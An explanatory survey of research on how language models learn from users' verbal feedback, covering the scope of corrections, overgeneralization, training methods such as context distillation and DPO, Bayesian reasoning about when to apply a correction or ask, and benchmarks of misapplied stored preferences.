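# Overgeneralization and misapplication when models learn from verbal feedback

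## How a sentence of feedback changes a model

Verbal feedback is a comment in ordinary language on what a language model did or should do, such as "too long", "that's wrong" or "use British spelling from now on". People who use chat assistants give it all the time, mostly unprompted. Developers would like their models to learn from it because the usual alternative, paying people to rate or rank answers, is slow and expensive. But a short comment leaves a lot unspecified, and a model that fills the gaps wrongly misapplies the feedback, which here means using it in any way its author did not intend.

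*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Suppose a user types this after seeing a smiley in a draft. A model that learns the right lesson leaves emojis out of every later email to the boss but still puts balloon emojis in a birthday message to the user's sister. If it drops them from the birthday message too, it has overgeneralized. It may also undergeneralize. For example, it might remove the smiley from the current draft but put a thumbs-up in next Monday's email to the boss, or it might not recognize that "write to Karen and ask for Thursday off" is a request for an email to the boss, whose name is Karen.

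The scope of feedback is the set of situations, times and people to which its author meant it to apply. Researchers test whether a model respects that scope with in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, out-of-scope prompts, which are unrelated to it, and near-scope prompts, which resemble the in-scope ones although the feedback does not apply to them. For example, one piece of feedback in Stephan and colleagues' data asks for bare code in reply to specific Python coding questions. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope, a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope, and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near-scope. Near-scope prompts are the hard ones, and even people may have to guess where the scope ends. The emoji rule probably covers a chat message to the boss, but the user never mentioned chat messages.

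### What words carry and what a rating carries

Most training on human judgement uses scalar labels, such as a star rating, a thumbs up or down, or a mark for the better of two answers. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a binary reward or a preference label as one bit of information per attempt. A thumbs down on the email to the boss could be about the smiley, the length or the greeting. It may be possible to tell which from thousands of labels from many users, but not from one label. Text can locate the error, name the constraint that the answer broke or suggest a fix. *Feedback Descent* (2025) similarly argues that bare comparisons discard why one answer is better and how to improve the other.

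In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both become a reward of 0.8, though the first response needs trimming and the second needs its typos fixed.

One large advantage of labels is that somebody has already done the interpreting. A thumbs down under an answer is an unfavourable judgement of that answer, whereas a sentence may be about something else, or may not be clearly favourable or unfavourable. Luo and colleagues point to remarks such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" as a reason to give up on numbers, since no number fits them. That is a fair point, but a model can easily misread a remark that a careful annotator cannot score. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Tayal, Sharma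 and colleagues (2026) also warn about methods that keep the whole critique in training. These methods preserve the most information, but they may produce models that follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones.

### Where the feedback goes

The simplest place to keep feedback is the current conversation. The sentence stays in the text that the model processes before each reply, so it can shape replies until the conversation ends. It doesn't carry over to later conversations, so by default the feedback undergeneralizes and the user has to repeat it.

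A stored memory avoids this problem. The software saves a note ("no emojis in emails to boss") and adds it to the prompts of later conversations. The model itself stays the same, and someone can inspect or delete the note. Stephan and colleagues point out that as notes pile up, the long prompts take a lot of computation to process, and it becomes hard to tell which notes apply to the current request. Tayal and colleagues add that bad notes propagate mistakes and outdated ones mislead.

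The last place is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Once training on the feedback has changed the weights, the prompt no longer needs to include the sentence. The change carries over to every conversation, including ones the user never had in mind, and the model no longer has a note to check a new request against. Systems can store feedback in more than one of these places. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps a text record of a user's preferences in the prompt and also updates the weights from the user's next message.

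### Training the feedback into the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. Fine-tuning on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

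where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. In plain terms, the training makes the given answers more probable. Somebody has to supply those answers, though, and a user who types one sentence has supplied none.

Context distillation trains the model on its own answers. A developer takes a prompt $x$, adds the feedback $z$, and samples an answer from the original model. The developer then removes $z$ and fine-tunes the model to give that answer to $x$ alone. The model learns to behave as if the feedback were still in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early version, which minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X))$. Here $C$ is the fixed context, $X$ is text from a large corpus, $p_0$ is the original model, and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures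 how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained a model to perform tasks without instructions in its prompt. Training raised its average score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7 across ten tasks. The model that had the instructions in its prompt scored 43.4.

Another of their experiments shows how training inputs affect scope. They numbered four classification tasks and distilled the instructions, so that the model should do the right task when given only its number. Then they shuffled the numbers and trained again. When the training inputs for each number came only from its own task, accuracy was 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because the model had largely learned to recognize the task from the kind of input and ignore the number. When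 each number was trained with inputs from all four tasks, accuracy with a wrong number fell to 16%, while accuracy with the right number was 70%. The same thing can happen in the emoji example. If every training prompt is an email to the boss, "no emojis to the boss" and "no emojis" fit the data equally well.

Current versions train the model on text it writes itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model answer without the context, then adjust its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer towards those of a copy that sees the context. On a text-based navigation game, this method reached 26.5% accuracy against 22.9% for the older one, a gap well within the spread between runs. The side effects differ more clearly. On IFEval, a test of instruction following unrelated to the game, the model scored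 67.3 before training, 65.1 after the older method and 67.1 after the newer one. This suggests that the newer method does less harm on out-of-scope prompts, but it isn't evidence about near-scope ones.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the context. In their example a user wants a yes or a no, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects: "I said YES or NO only." For each token $i$ of the original answer, the method computes

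$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the token without having seen the objection, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives the same token, at the same point in the answer, once the objection is in its prompt. Training raises tokens that the objection makes more likely and lowers those it makes less likely. Some 14,000 logged conversations took the model Qwen3-8B from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. A benchmark of general quality might well miss a complaint about one yes-or-no question that had made the model curt somewhere else.

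Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on pairs of answers. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of such triples.
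- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the model's probability for an answer with its probability before training. At the start the ratio equals 1 for both answers, so the bracket is $\log\sigma(0)$ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the emoji-free email and halves that of the one with the smiley, the loss with $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.22, and further training can reduce it only a little. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is still 0.63, and training keeps pushing the model away from the reference. Training gives the most weight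 to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

A single sentence of feedback can yield such pairs. The model answers a prompt, then revises its answer using the feedback, and the revision counts as preferred. Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO, does this for in-scope prompts. But the DPO loss covers only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so the sister's birthday message may change unpredictably unless something else in the training constrains it.

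Many of these experiments train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full weights. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices, which stays frozen. Training an adapter takes little compute, and a developer can keep a separate one for each correction and remove it later.

Researchers then have to check the result. They can detect an emoji with a simple rule, but no rule can tell whether an email has become less aggressive, so they often give that comparison to a strong language model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Stephan and colleagues could write rules for 14 of their 100 pieces of feedback and used GPT-4 for the rest. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) cites evidence that such judges are biased toward longer answers, regardless of quality.

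### Five questions for any reader of feedback

All of these methods require a person, a classifier or the model itself to first work out what the comment means. That involves answering five questions.

1. Is this about the answer at all? Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who told a model of an interest in how it works, read the reply, and asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their software marked this as feedback on the reply, while they took it for a new request. The misreading here is a phantom complaint: the model learns to avoid an answer that nobody objected to.

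2. Is it favourable? "Wonderful, exactly what I needed", from someone whose files a script has just deleted, is sarcasm. An automatic reader that counts it as approval has made a false accept, and training on it reinforces the failure. The reverse error punishes a good answer.

3. Does it ask for something? "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", an example from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, has the form of a yes-or-no question, and a model that merely says yes has missed a request. "This paragraph is rather formal" may be only an evaluation, a statement of how good or bad something is. A model that takes it as an order rewrites a paragraph the user wanted to keep.

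4. Which part does it concern? One user in Liu and colleagues' data wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The praise belongs to the steps already there and the request to the missing ones. If the reader mixes them up, the model changes what the user liked or leaves the fault alone. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback concerns the latest answer, and concede that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts before training, because one message may support several changes with different scopes.

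5. Where else does it apply? Too generous an answer gives overgeneralization, and too strict a one gives undergeneralization.

### The usual taxonomy of feedback in chats

Researchers who search chat logs for feedback mostly use five categories from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. One author annotated 300 conversations from a public collection. After filtering, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. The examples below continue the email case.

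| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Write my boss a short, plain email about Friday." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted it without emojis." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Did you mention the deadline?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you, great!" | 9 |

People do not fully agree on these labels. The standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 0.65 for whether a message contains feedback. Liu and colleagues, who adopted the same categories, report 0.70 for that question and 0.60 for the full set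 of labels. Any score for an automatic reader depends on human labels that are about this reliable.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) still uses the scheme, with a model sorting user messages under the same kind of codes. The scheme covers the first three questions reasonably well. It is weaker on which part a comment concerns, since Liu and colleagues gave a single label even to a message that mixed praise with a request. It has no code for scope, so "No, I wanted it without emojis" goes into the same category whether the user means this one email, every email to the boss, or everything the model writes.

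## What determines where a correction applies

A user who types a correction rarely spells out its scope. The doubt can concern any of three dimensions: situations, time or people.

Suppose a user reads a draft email to a client and types "Too long." She may want the model to shorten only this draft, every work email, or everything it writes for her. Stephan and colleagues mention a user who wants concise work emails but more detailed personal ones, so even a lasting preference for brevity can have limits that aren't clear from the comment.

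It is hard to tell when "No meat this week" stops applying, because the user's reason for it may outlast the week. Suppose that on Friday she asks for a menu for next Tuesday. The menu can include a roast if she gave up meat for a bet that ends on Sunday, but not if she did it for a houseguest who has decided to stay on. A saved note that reads "does not eat meat" omits the time limit and could stay wrong for years.

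It can be hard to tell which users a correction should apply to. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction is right for this user, or perhaps only when she cooks for a particular friend. If a developer trains it into shared weights, people who ask for a carbonara may get one without eggs or bacon. The researchers therefore used a model to judge whether each comment should apply to all future users with the same question, and it accepted a little under half of them.

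The wording of a comment rarely settles where it applies, because people use the same short phrases for narrow and broad complaints. Li and colleagues instead ask whether every fully valid answer to the original task would have to satisfy the comment. If the user asked for at most 100 words and got 200, "too long" identifies a fault, and the model can learn it as a default. If she set no limit, a longer email was also valid, so the comment only picks among valid answers, and Li and colleagues treat it as conditional. The vegan remark is conditional too, since a recipe with cheese does answer a request for pasta. This test helps separate faults from tastes, but it doesn't determine how broadly a taste applies.

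Overgeneralization and undergeneralization come from the same guess about scope. If a model is 60% sure that a correction covers the next email, it has a 40% chance of overgeneralizing if it applies the correction and a 60% chance of undergeneralizing if it doesn't. Making the model more cautious about applying corrections reduces overgeneralization but increases undergeneralization. Stephan and colleagues found that, among the existing methods they compared, those that followed feedback better on in-scope prompts also changed answers to out-of-scope prompts more. Their own method, which adds near-scope prompts to the training data, weakened the link between the two. To reduce both errors at once, a model needs better evidence about scope or must use the evidence it has better.

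### Generic sentences

Linguists have long studied a similar problem. Generic sentences such as "Dogs bark" state a generalization without specifying how many cases it covers, and habitual sentences such as "John runs" do the same for a person's actions. "I like my emails short" is also a generalization that doesn't specify how many emails it covers.

No fixed share of cases determines whether a generalization like "Robins lay eggs" is true. That sentence sounds true and "Robins are female" sounds wrong, although each holds for about half of all robins. "Mosquitos carry malaria" sounds true, although very few mosquitos do.

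Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, give all these sentences one simple meaning. Let $p$ be the prevalence, the probability that the next member of the category has the property. The sentence is true if $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, which the listener doesn't know. After hearing the sentence $u$, the listener believes

$$L(p, t \mid u) \propto [p > t]\; P(t)\, P(p).$$

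The bracket is 1 if $p > t$ and 0 otherwise, $P(p)$ is what the listener believed about the prevalence beforehand, and $P(t)$ spreads evenly over the possible thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of thresholds that lie below $p$ is $p$ itself, so averaging over $t$ leaves

$$L(p \mid u) \propto p\, P(p).$$

Hearing the sentence therefore multiplies the listener's prior probability for each prevalence by that prevalence. If the listener began by thinking every prevalence equally likely, the expected prevalence rises only modestly, from 1/2 to 2/3. The result depends mostly on the prior. In many kinds of animals none lay eggs, and in the rest about half do, because only the females lay. So a listener who hears that an unfamiliar animal lays eggs rules out zero and settles on about half. But about half of nearly every species is female, so the listener learns nothing new from "Robins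 are female", and Tessler and Goodman think this is why it sounds odd. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) builds on this idea of combining a simple meaning with a complicated inference, and notes that it fits the evidence that people learn and process generics easily.

"I like my emails short" and "I like a joke in my emails" have the same grammar. But most listeners would apply the first to nearly every email and the second to a few, because hardly anyone wants a joke in a letter of condolence, for example.

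Tessler and Goodman treat $p$ as a prediction rather than a count of past cases, so "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true of a clerk even if no such mail has ever come, and "Supreme Court Justices have even social security numbers" sounds false even if all nine happen to have them. Similarly, a user can set a rule for contracts before the first contract arrives, and correcting three emails that all went out on a Tuesday doesn't create a rule about Tuesdays.

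Leslie proposed a rival account in 2008, in which generics express an innate tendency to extend characteristic or striking properties to a whole kind. On that view, a complaint about a deleted file would be generalized further than one about a comma. Tessler and Goodman can accept this, as long as striking properties work by raising the prevalence people expect.

They report that their model closely matched people's judgements of generics, habituals and statements about causes, and that simpler models matched them less well. But their participants were told how common a property was and judged whether a sentence about it was acceptable. A model that receives a correction is given the sentence and has to infer which cases it applies to.

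### Why the speaker chose these words

Most corrections concern the immediate situation. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is choosing a flight, and she may also be expressing a general preference for that airline. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) treats her choice of words as evidence. If that flight is also the expensive one, she could have called it "the expensive flight". She named the airline instead, so the airline probably matters to her, but the agent should stay unsure whether she likes paying more.

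In their model, a speaker with preferences $r$ says $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid r) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid r) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid r).$$

$P_{\text{action}}$ is the probability that the speaker chooses these words to get the right flight now, and $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability that the speaker chooses them to describe the preferences themselves. The weight $\alpha$ is the speaker's "nearsightedness". The listener reverses the model to infer which preferences would have made these words likely.

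To test this, Lin and colleagues paired crowd workers for a booking game. One player saw a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features and told the other which of three flights to book. The researchers then checked how often the model could use the preferences it had inferred to pick the right flight from new sets of three. It scored 59.1% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 57.8% with $\alpha = 0$, and 52.8% with $\alpha = 1$, when it learned only from which flight the words singled out. For comparison, knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly would give 60.2%. These figures come from the 91 games in which the players had understood each other best, so the model would probably infer ordinary users' preferences less accurately.

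Choosing the better of the two extreme versions in each round, with hindsight, raised the score to 62.9%, so it would help to know which remarks are nearsighted. Lin and colleagues leave that question open. In their example, the scope of the remark is unclear, since a user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be pointing at a flight. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) later reused descriptions from the game and, in a test on 20 sets of preferences, estimated the preferences accurately from fewer examples than standard preference-label training needed.

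Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, try to infer the nearsightedness as well. They describe it by a horizon $H$, the number of choices that the listener will make on the strength of one remark. The speaker picks words to maximize

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}},$$

where the two terms are the listener's expected reward in the present situation and in unknown later ones. At $H = 1$ the speaker cares only about the present, and at $H = 4$ the future gets three quarters of the weight.

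In their experiment, 99 people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms. For each tourist, they chose from menus either an instruction (take this mushroom) or a description (spotted ones are good), knowing whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches. They favoured instructions when there were no more patches to visit and descriptions otherwise. A listener can therefore take an instruction as a sign of narrow scope and a description as a sign of broad scope. A listener that inferred horizon and preferences together earned an average future reward of 0.94, against 0.79 for one that took the words literally. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. Sumers and colleagues explain that a listener that wrongly assumes the speaker has a horizon of $H = 1$ generalizes too cautiously, while one that wrongly assumes a long horizon risks overgeneralizing.

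By this logic, "Cut the second paragraph" is probably a local correction and "I hate long emails" is probably a general one. "Too long" falls somewhere in between, and the menus in the experiment included no option that vague.

### "Too long", worked through

Applied to corrections, the model says that

$$P(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, P(u \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is a scope and $u$ is what the user said. $P(s)$ is the prior probability of that scope, before the user spoke, and $P(u \mid s)$ is the chance that a speaker who meant $s$ would have said just $u$. The numbers in this example are invented.

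| Scope | Prior | Chance of "Too long" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This email | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| All work emails | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All writing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The chances fall as the scope widens because a user who wanted everything shorter would more likely have said so. Listeners reason the same way when they hear "I ate some of the cookies" and infer that the speaker left a few.

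The correction applies to the next work email if the user meant all work emails or all writing, which has probability 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. It applies to a personal letter only if the user meant all writing, which has probability 0.12. The next work email is therefore more likely covered than not, even though "this email" is the most likely single scope. Software that saved only the most likely scope would fail to apply the correction to the next work email.

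### When to apply and when to ask

What the model should do also depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the correction covers the case at hand, $a$ the cost of applying it where it doesn't belong, and $o$ the cost of omitting it where it does. Applying has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$ and omitting one of $po$, so applying is better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+o}.$$

If wrongly shortening an email is as bad as leaving it too long, the threshold is 0.5. The next work email is just above that, so the model shortens it. If wrongly shortening it is twice as bad, perhaps because the model might omit a deadline, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the model should leave the length alone. The model should shorten the personal letter only if leaving it too long is more than seven times as bad as wrongly shortening it.

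The model can also ask. Let $q$ be the cost of a question, and suppose the answer settles the matter. Asking is then best when $q$ is lower than both of the other expected costs, which means

$$\frac{q}{o} < p < 1 - \frac{q}{a}.$$

With $a = o = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, the model should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. For the next work email, the expected loss is 0.48 from applying the correction, 0.52 from omitting it and 0.2 from asking, so the model should ask. For the letter, the expected loss from omitting it is only 0.12, so asking would waste the user's time. If $q$ were above 0.5, asking would never be the best choice.

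*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general form of this result. When the expected value of each option is a straight line in $p$, the best option is the one with the highest line, so the choice can change only where lines cross. The basic idea is much older. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles that software should weigh the cost of a dialogue against its uncertainty about the user's goals.

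### Where the numbers would come from

There is little in existing research to replace the invented priors. Lin and colleagues drew their players' preferences at random, so their model could start from a uniform prior. They left natural priors, such as most people's preference for cheap flights, to later work.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained preferences in records of real user activity and found that users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. The sample included only preferences that users had already sustained for a while, so it doesn't establish that most preferences last. A short-term request such as "no meat this week" would probably have been excluded.

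Some systems barely distinguish how long preferences last. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses the term "preference flattening" for memory software that treats a one-off mention like a long-held habit. *MemBubble* (2026) screens stored preferences with a rubric that discards passing moods and wishes tied to a text the user supplied, such as one to translate or polish. The rubric acts as a crude prior that gives each preference a probability of either 0 or 1 of applying later. If a user said "too long" about an email the model was polishing, the rubric would discard the comment as tied to that email, and the next email would be just as long.

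Knowing the particular user should help more. If she has already asked for shorter reports and shorter slides, the priors might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The same two-word correction then applies to the next work email with probability 0.77 and to the personal letter with probability 0.34.

The probability of the wording under each possible scope is also hard to estimate. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chat assistants, rarely went beyond local corrections to the task at hand. Perhaps most corrections are meant locally, which would favour a prior weighted towards narrow scopes. But people may also phrase corrections locally whatever scope they intend. In that case the wording carries no information about scope, and the posterior in the example equals the prior, which is 0.70 for the next work email and 0.30 for the letter. A model that assumed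 the user chose her words carefully would then apply the correction too rarely.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also doubt that anyone has trustworthy priors or robust estimates of these chances. They have a language model propose possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. They avoid using the model's own probabilities as scores because typos and text length can shift them.

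Any method for deciding where a correction applies needs the user's actual words, but memory software often rewrites them. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first hints that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model's note dropped that hint but kept the other statement unchanged, and the reverse never happened. The memory program mem0 dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. Explicit end dates were kept, so the time limit in "no meat until Sunday" should be more likely to be kept than the one in "no meat for now". People drop qualifiers too. Tessler and Goodman cite a finding that adults who read "Most spiders shed their skin" tend to recall it as "Spiders shed their skin".

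Losing the user's wording can change what a model does later. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the notes that used "works" and 40% of those that used "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, Kimi K2.6 tended to show the opposite pattern, and the verb form made no difference for several models. Panthi and colleagues recommend storing the user's own wording with its date. That seems right, although some models will not use it.

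### Users who have not decided

The formula assumes that the user has a scope in mind, but a user who types "Too long" may have thought only about the email in front of her. Neither experiment above could detect this, because Lin and colleagues gave their players a full set of preferences and Sumers and colleagues told theirs what each tourist would do next. Corrections with no intended scope may be common in practice. One participant in *Feedback by Design* said that "explaining why [a response is wrong] is hard", and a user who can't say what is wrong is unlikely to have worked out where else the same thing would be wrong.

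For such a user, 0.52 is best understood as a forecast of what she would say if the next email were the same length. She may also decide differently later. In Tessler and Goodman's theory, a listener who hears "Elephants live in Africa" concludes that most or all of them do, and when the speaker adds "and Asia", the listener retreats to "some" without finding a contradiction. In the same way, "Too long" on Monday and "this one needs more detail" on Wednesday are compatible. A model that stayed uncertain about where Monday's correction applied can narrow its scope, whereas a model that stored it as a firm rule now has two conflicting rules.

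Asking an undecided user can create a broad rule that she never had in mind. If the model asks "Should I keep all your emails short?", she may say yes just to get on with her work. The threshold for asking is based on the assumption that the answer settles the matter, which may not be true here.

### Whether a question is worth the interruption

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system that simulates the user's likely answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. In a test with household tasks, the system satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a version that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked less as they put more effort into reasoning.

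They also tested a case in which the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. The system often calculated that asking a question was no better than answering and waiting for the correction. The same holds in the email example if the user can fix either error with a quick remark. Suppose this lowers $a$ and $o$ to 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.14 for applying, 0.16 for omitting and still 0.2 for asking, so the model should shorten the email without asking.

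This depends on the user noticing the error. She will notice an overlong email but may well miss that a short one lacks a sentence she would have wanted. If nobody catches the mistake and each wrongly shortened email counts as a loss of 1, ten of them bring the expected loss from applying the correction to 4.8, compared with 0.2 for asking a single question. The problem is worse when a developer trains feedback into the model for everyone, because the person who gets the eggless carbonara never made the comment and can't tell where the change came from.

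The burden a question puts on the user is itself uncertain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, and a simulated user doesn't lose patience. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts this burden from the task reward, $U = R - \lambda A$, where $R$ is the reward, $A$ is the burden on the user's attention and $\lambda$ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of $A$. $A$ increases with the number of questions and with how demanding they are, since even a useful question can be hard to read. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds, citing older experiments on interruption, that the burden also depends on when the question is asked.

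When a user says a work email is too long, the model can ask whether she wants personal letters shortened too. Asking right away has the advantage that she still remembers what bothered her. But the question is pointless if she never has the model write letters, so it may be better to wait until the first doubtful case. A quicker option is for the model to shorten the draft and add, "I'll keep your work emails short from now on." The user can ignore that line if it is right, and if it is wrong, she can catch the mistake before it affects another email.

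## Remembered preferences applied in the wrong situation

A model with a stored note such as "likes jokes in emails" has to decide for each new request whether the note applies. In 2026, several research groups measured how well models do this. In most of these tests the preference is already in the prompt, so the errors don't come from a missing note.

The most informative figure is selectivity, which is how often the model applies a preference where it fits minus how often it applies one where it doesn't. Perfect judgement scores 100 points. A model could avoid all misapplication by ignoring its notes, or follow every preference by applying all of them everywhere, but neither strategy would be much use, and both score 0.

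### Formal letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write messages to recipients such as a tax agent, a court clerk or a landlord, on behalf of ten invented users. Each user has a memory of about 152 items, five of which are preferences about writing: a role, a style, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. One user wants to be called "Joker" and likes bold type, sarcasm, the layout of a school newsletter and the perspective of an elementary school teacher. Bold type might suit a letter to a tax agent, but sarcasm would not. Ten users with five preferences each, across 39 combinations of recipient and task, give 1,950 cases to judge.

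Three of the researchers separately marked which preferences suit which letters, and the test includes only cases where all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of a user's five preferences suit a given letter. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether the finished letter reflected each preference.

Let $g = 1$ if a preference suits the letter and $g = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $z = 1$ if the judge finds the preference in the letter and $z = 0$ if not, and let $N$ count the cases. The misapplication rate (MR) and the appropriate application rate (AAR) are

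$$\text{MR} = \frac{N(g=0,\ z=1)}{N(g=0)}, \qquad \text{AAR} = \frac{N(g=1,\ z=1)}{N(g=1)}.$$

Overgeneralization raises MR, and undergeneralization lowers AAR. Selectivity is AAR − MR. The table gives the rates as percentages for four of the models, with the ordinary prompt and with an added instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences.

| Model | MR | AAR | Selectivity | MR, instructed | AAR, instructed | Selectivity, instructed |
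|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 84.9 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 84.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 34.9 | 14.0 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 86.6 | 65.0 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied an average of about 2.9 of the 3.3 unsuitable preferences per letter, and GPT-5.2 applied about 1.4. One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another letter described a rental history that "looks about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results.

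The unsuitable preferences also made some letters less effective. A judge model rated how well each letter achieved its purpose on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 4.9 without preferences in memory to 3.7 with them, while GPT-5.2's stayed just above 4.9.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models follow preferences more or less strongly across the board, whether or not the preferences suit the situation, since models with a higher AAR tended to have a higher MR. Their figures support this only loosely. Eight of the ten models have AARs between 81% and 89%, but their MRs range from 41% to 86%. So most of the models are about equally good at applying a suitable preference and differ mainly in how often they apply an unsuitable one.

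Both rates rose in the two model families compared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In one reasoning trace, the model treated the preferences as a checklist and counted the newsletter layout, the sarcasm and "Joker" as requirements it had met. In a more successful trace, for an immigration interview, the model considered whether each preference suited the recipient and dropped those that didn't.

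The added instruction, which begins "Only include preferences that are appropriate for the given task", reversed the effect of reasoning. With it, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B had a lower MR and a higher AAR than the version without reasoning. Perhaps reasoning mostly helps a model follow the prompt as it interprets it. A model that interprets the prompt as a request to use every preference would then apply them more thoroughly.

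### The same request in two situations

A tax agent fairly obviously shouldn't get a sarcastic newsletter, but everyday requests often give fainter hints about whether a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs in which the preference and the request stay the same and only the situation changes. In one pair, a user who finds "anything less than mouth-numbing" not worth ordering asks what to order at a noodle place. In one situation nobody is sharing her bowl, and in the other she is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. She still likes hot food in both, but her taste should guide the answer only when she isn't sharing.

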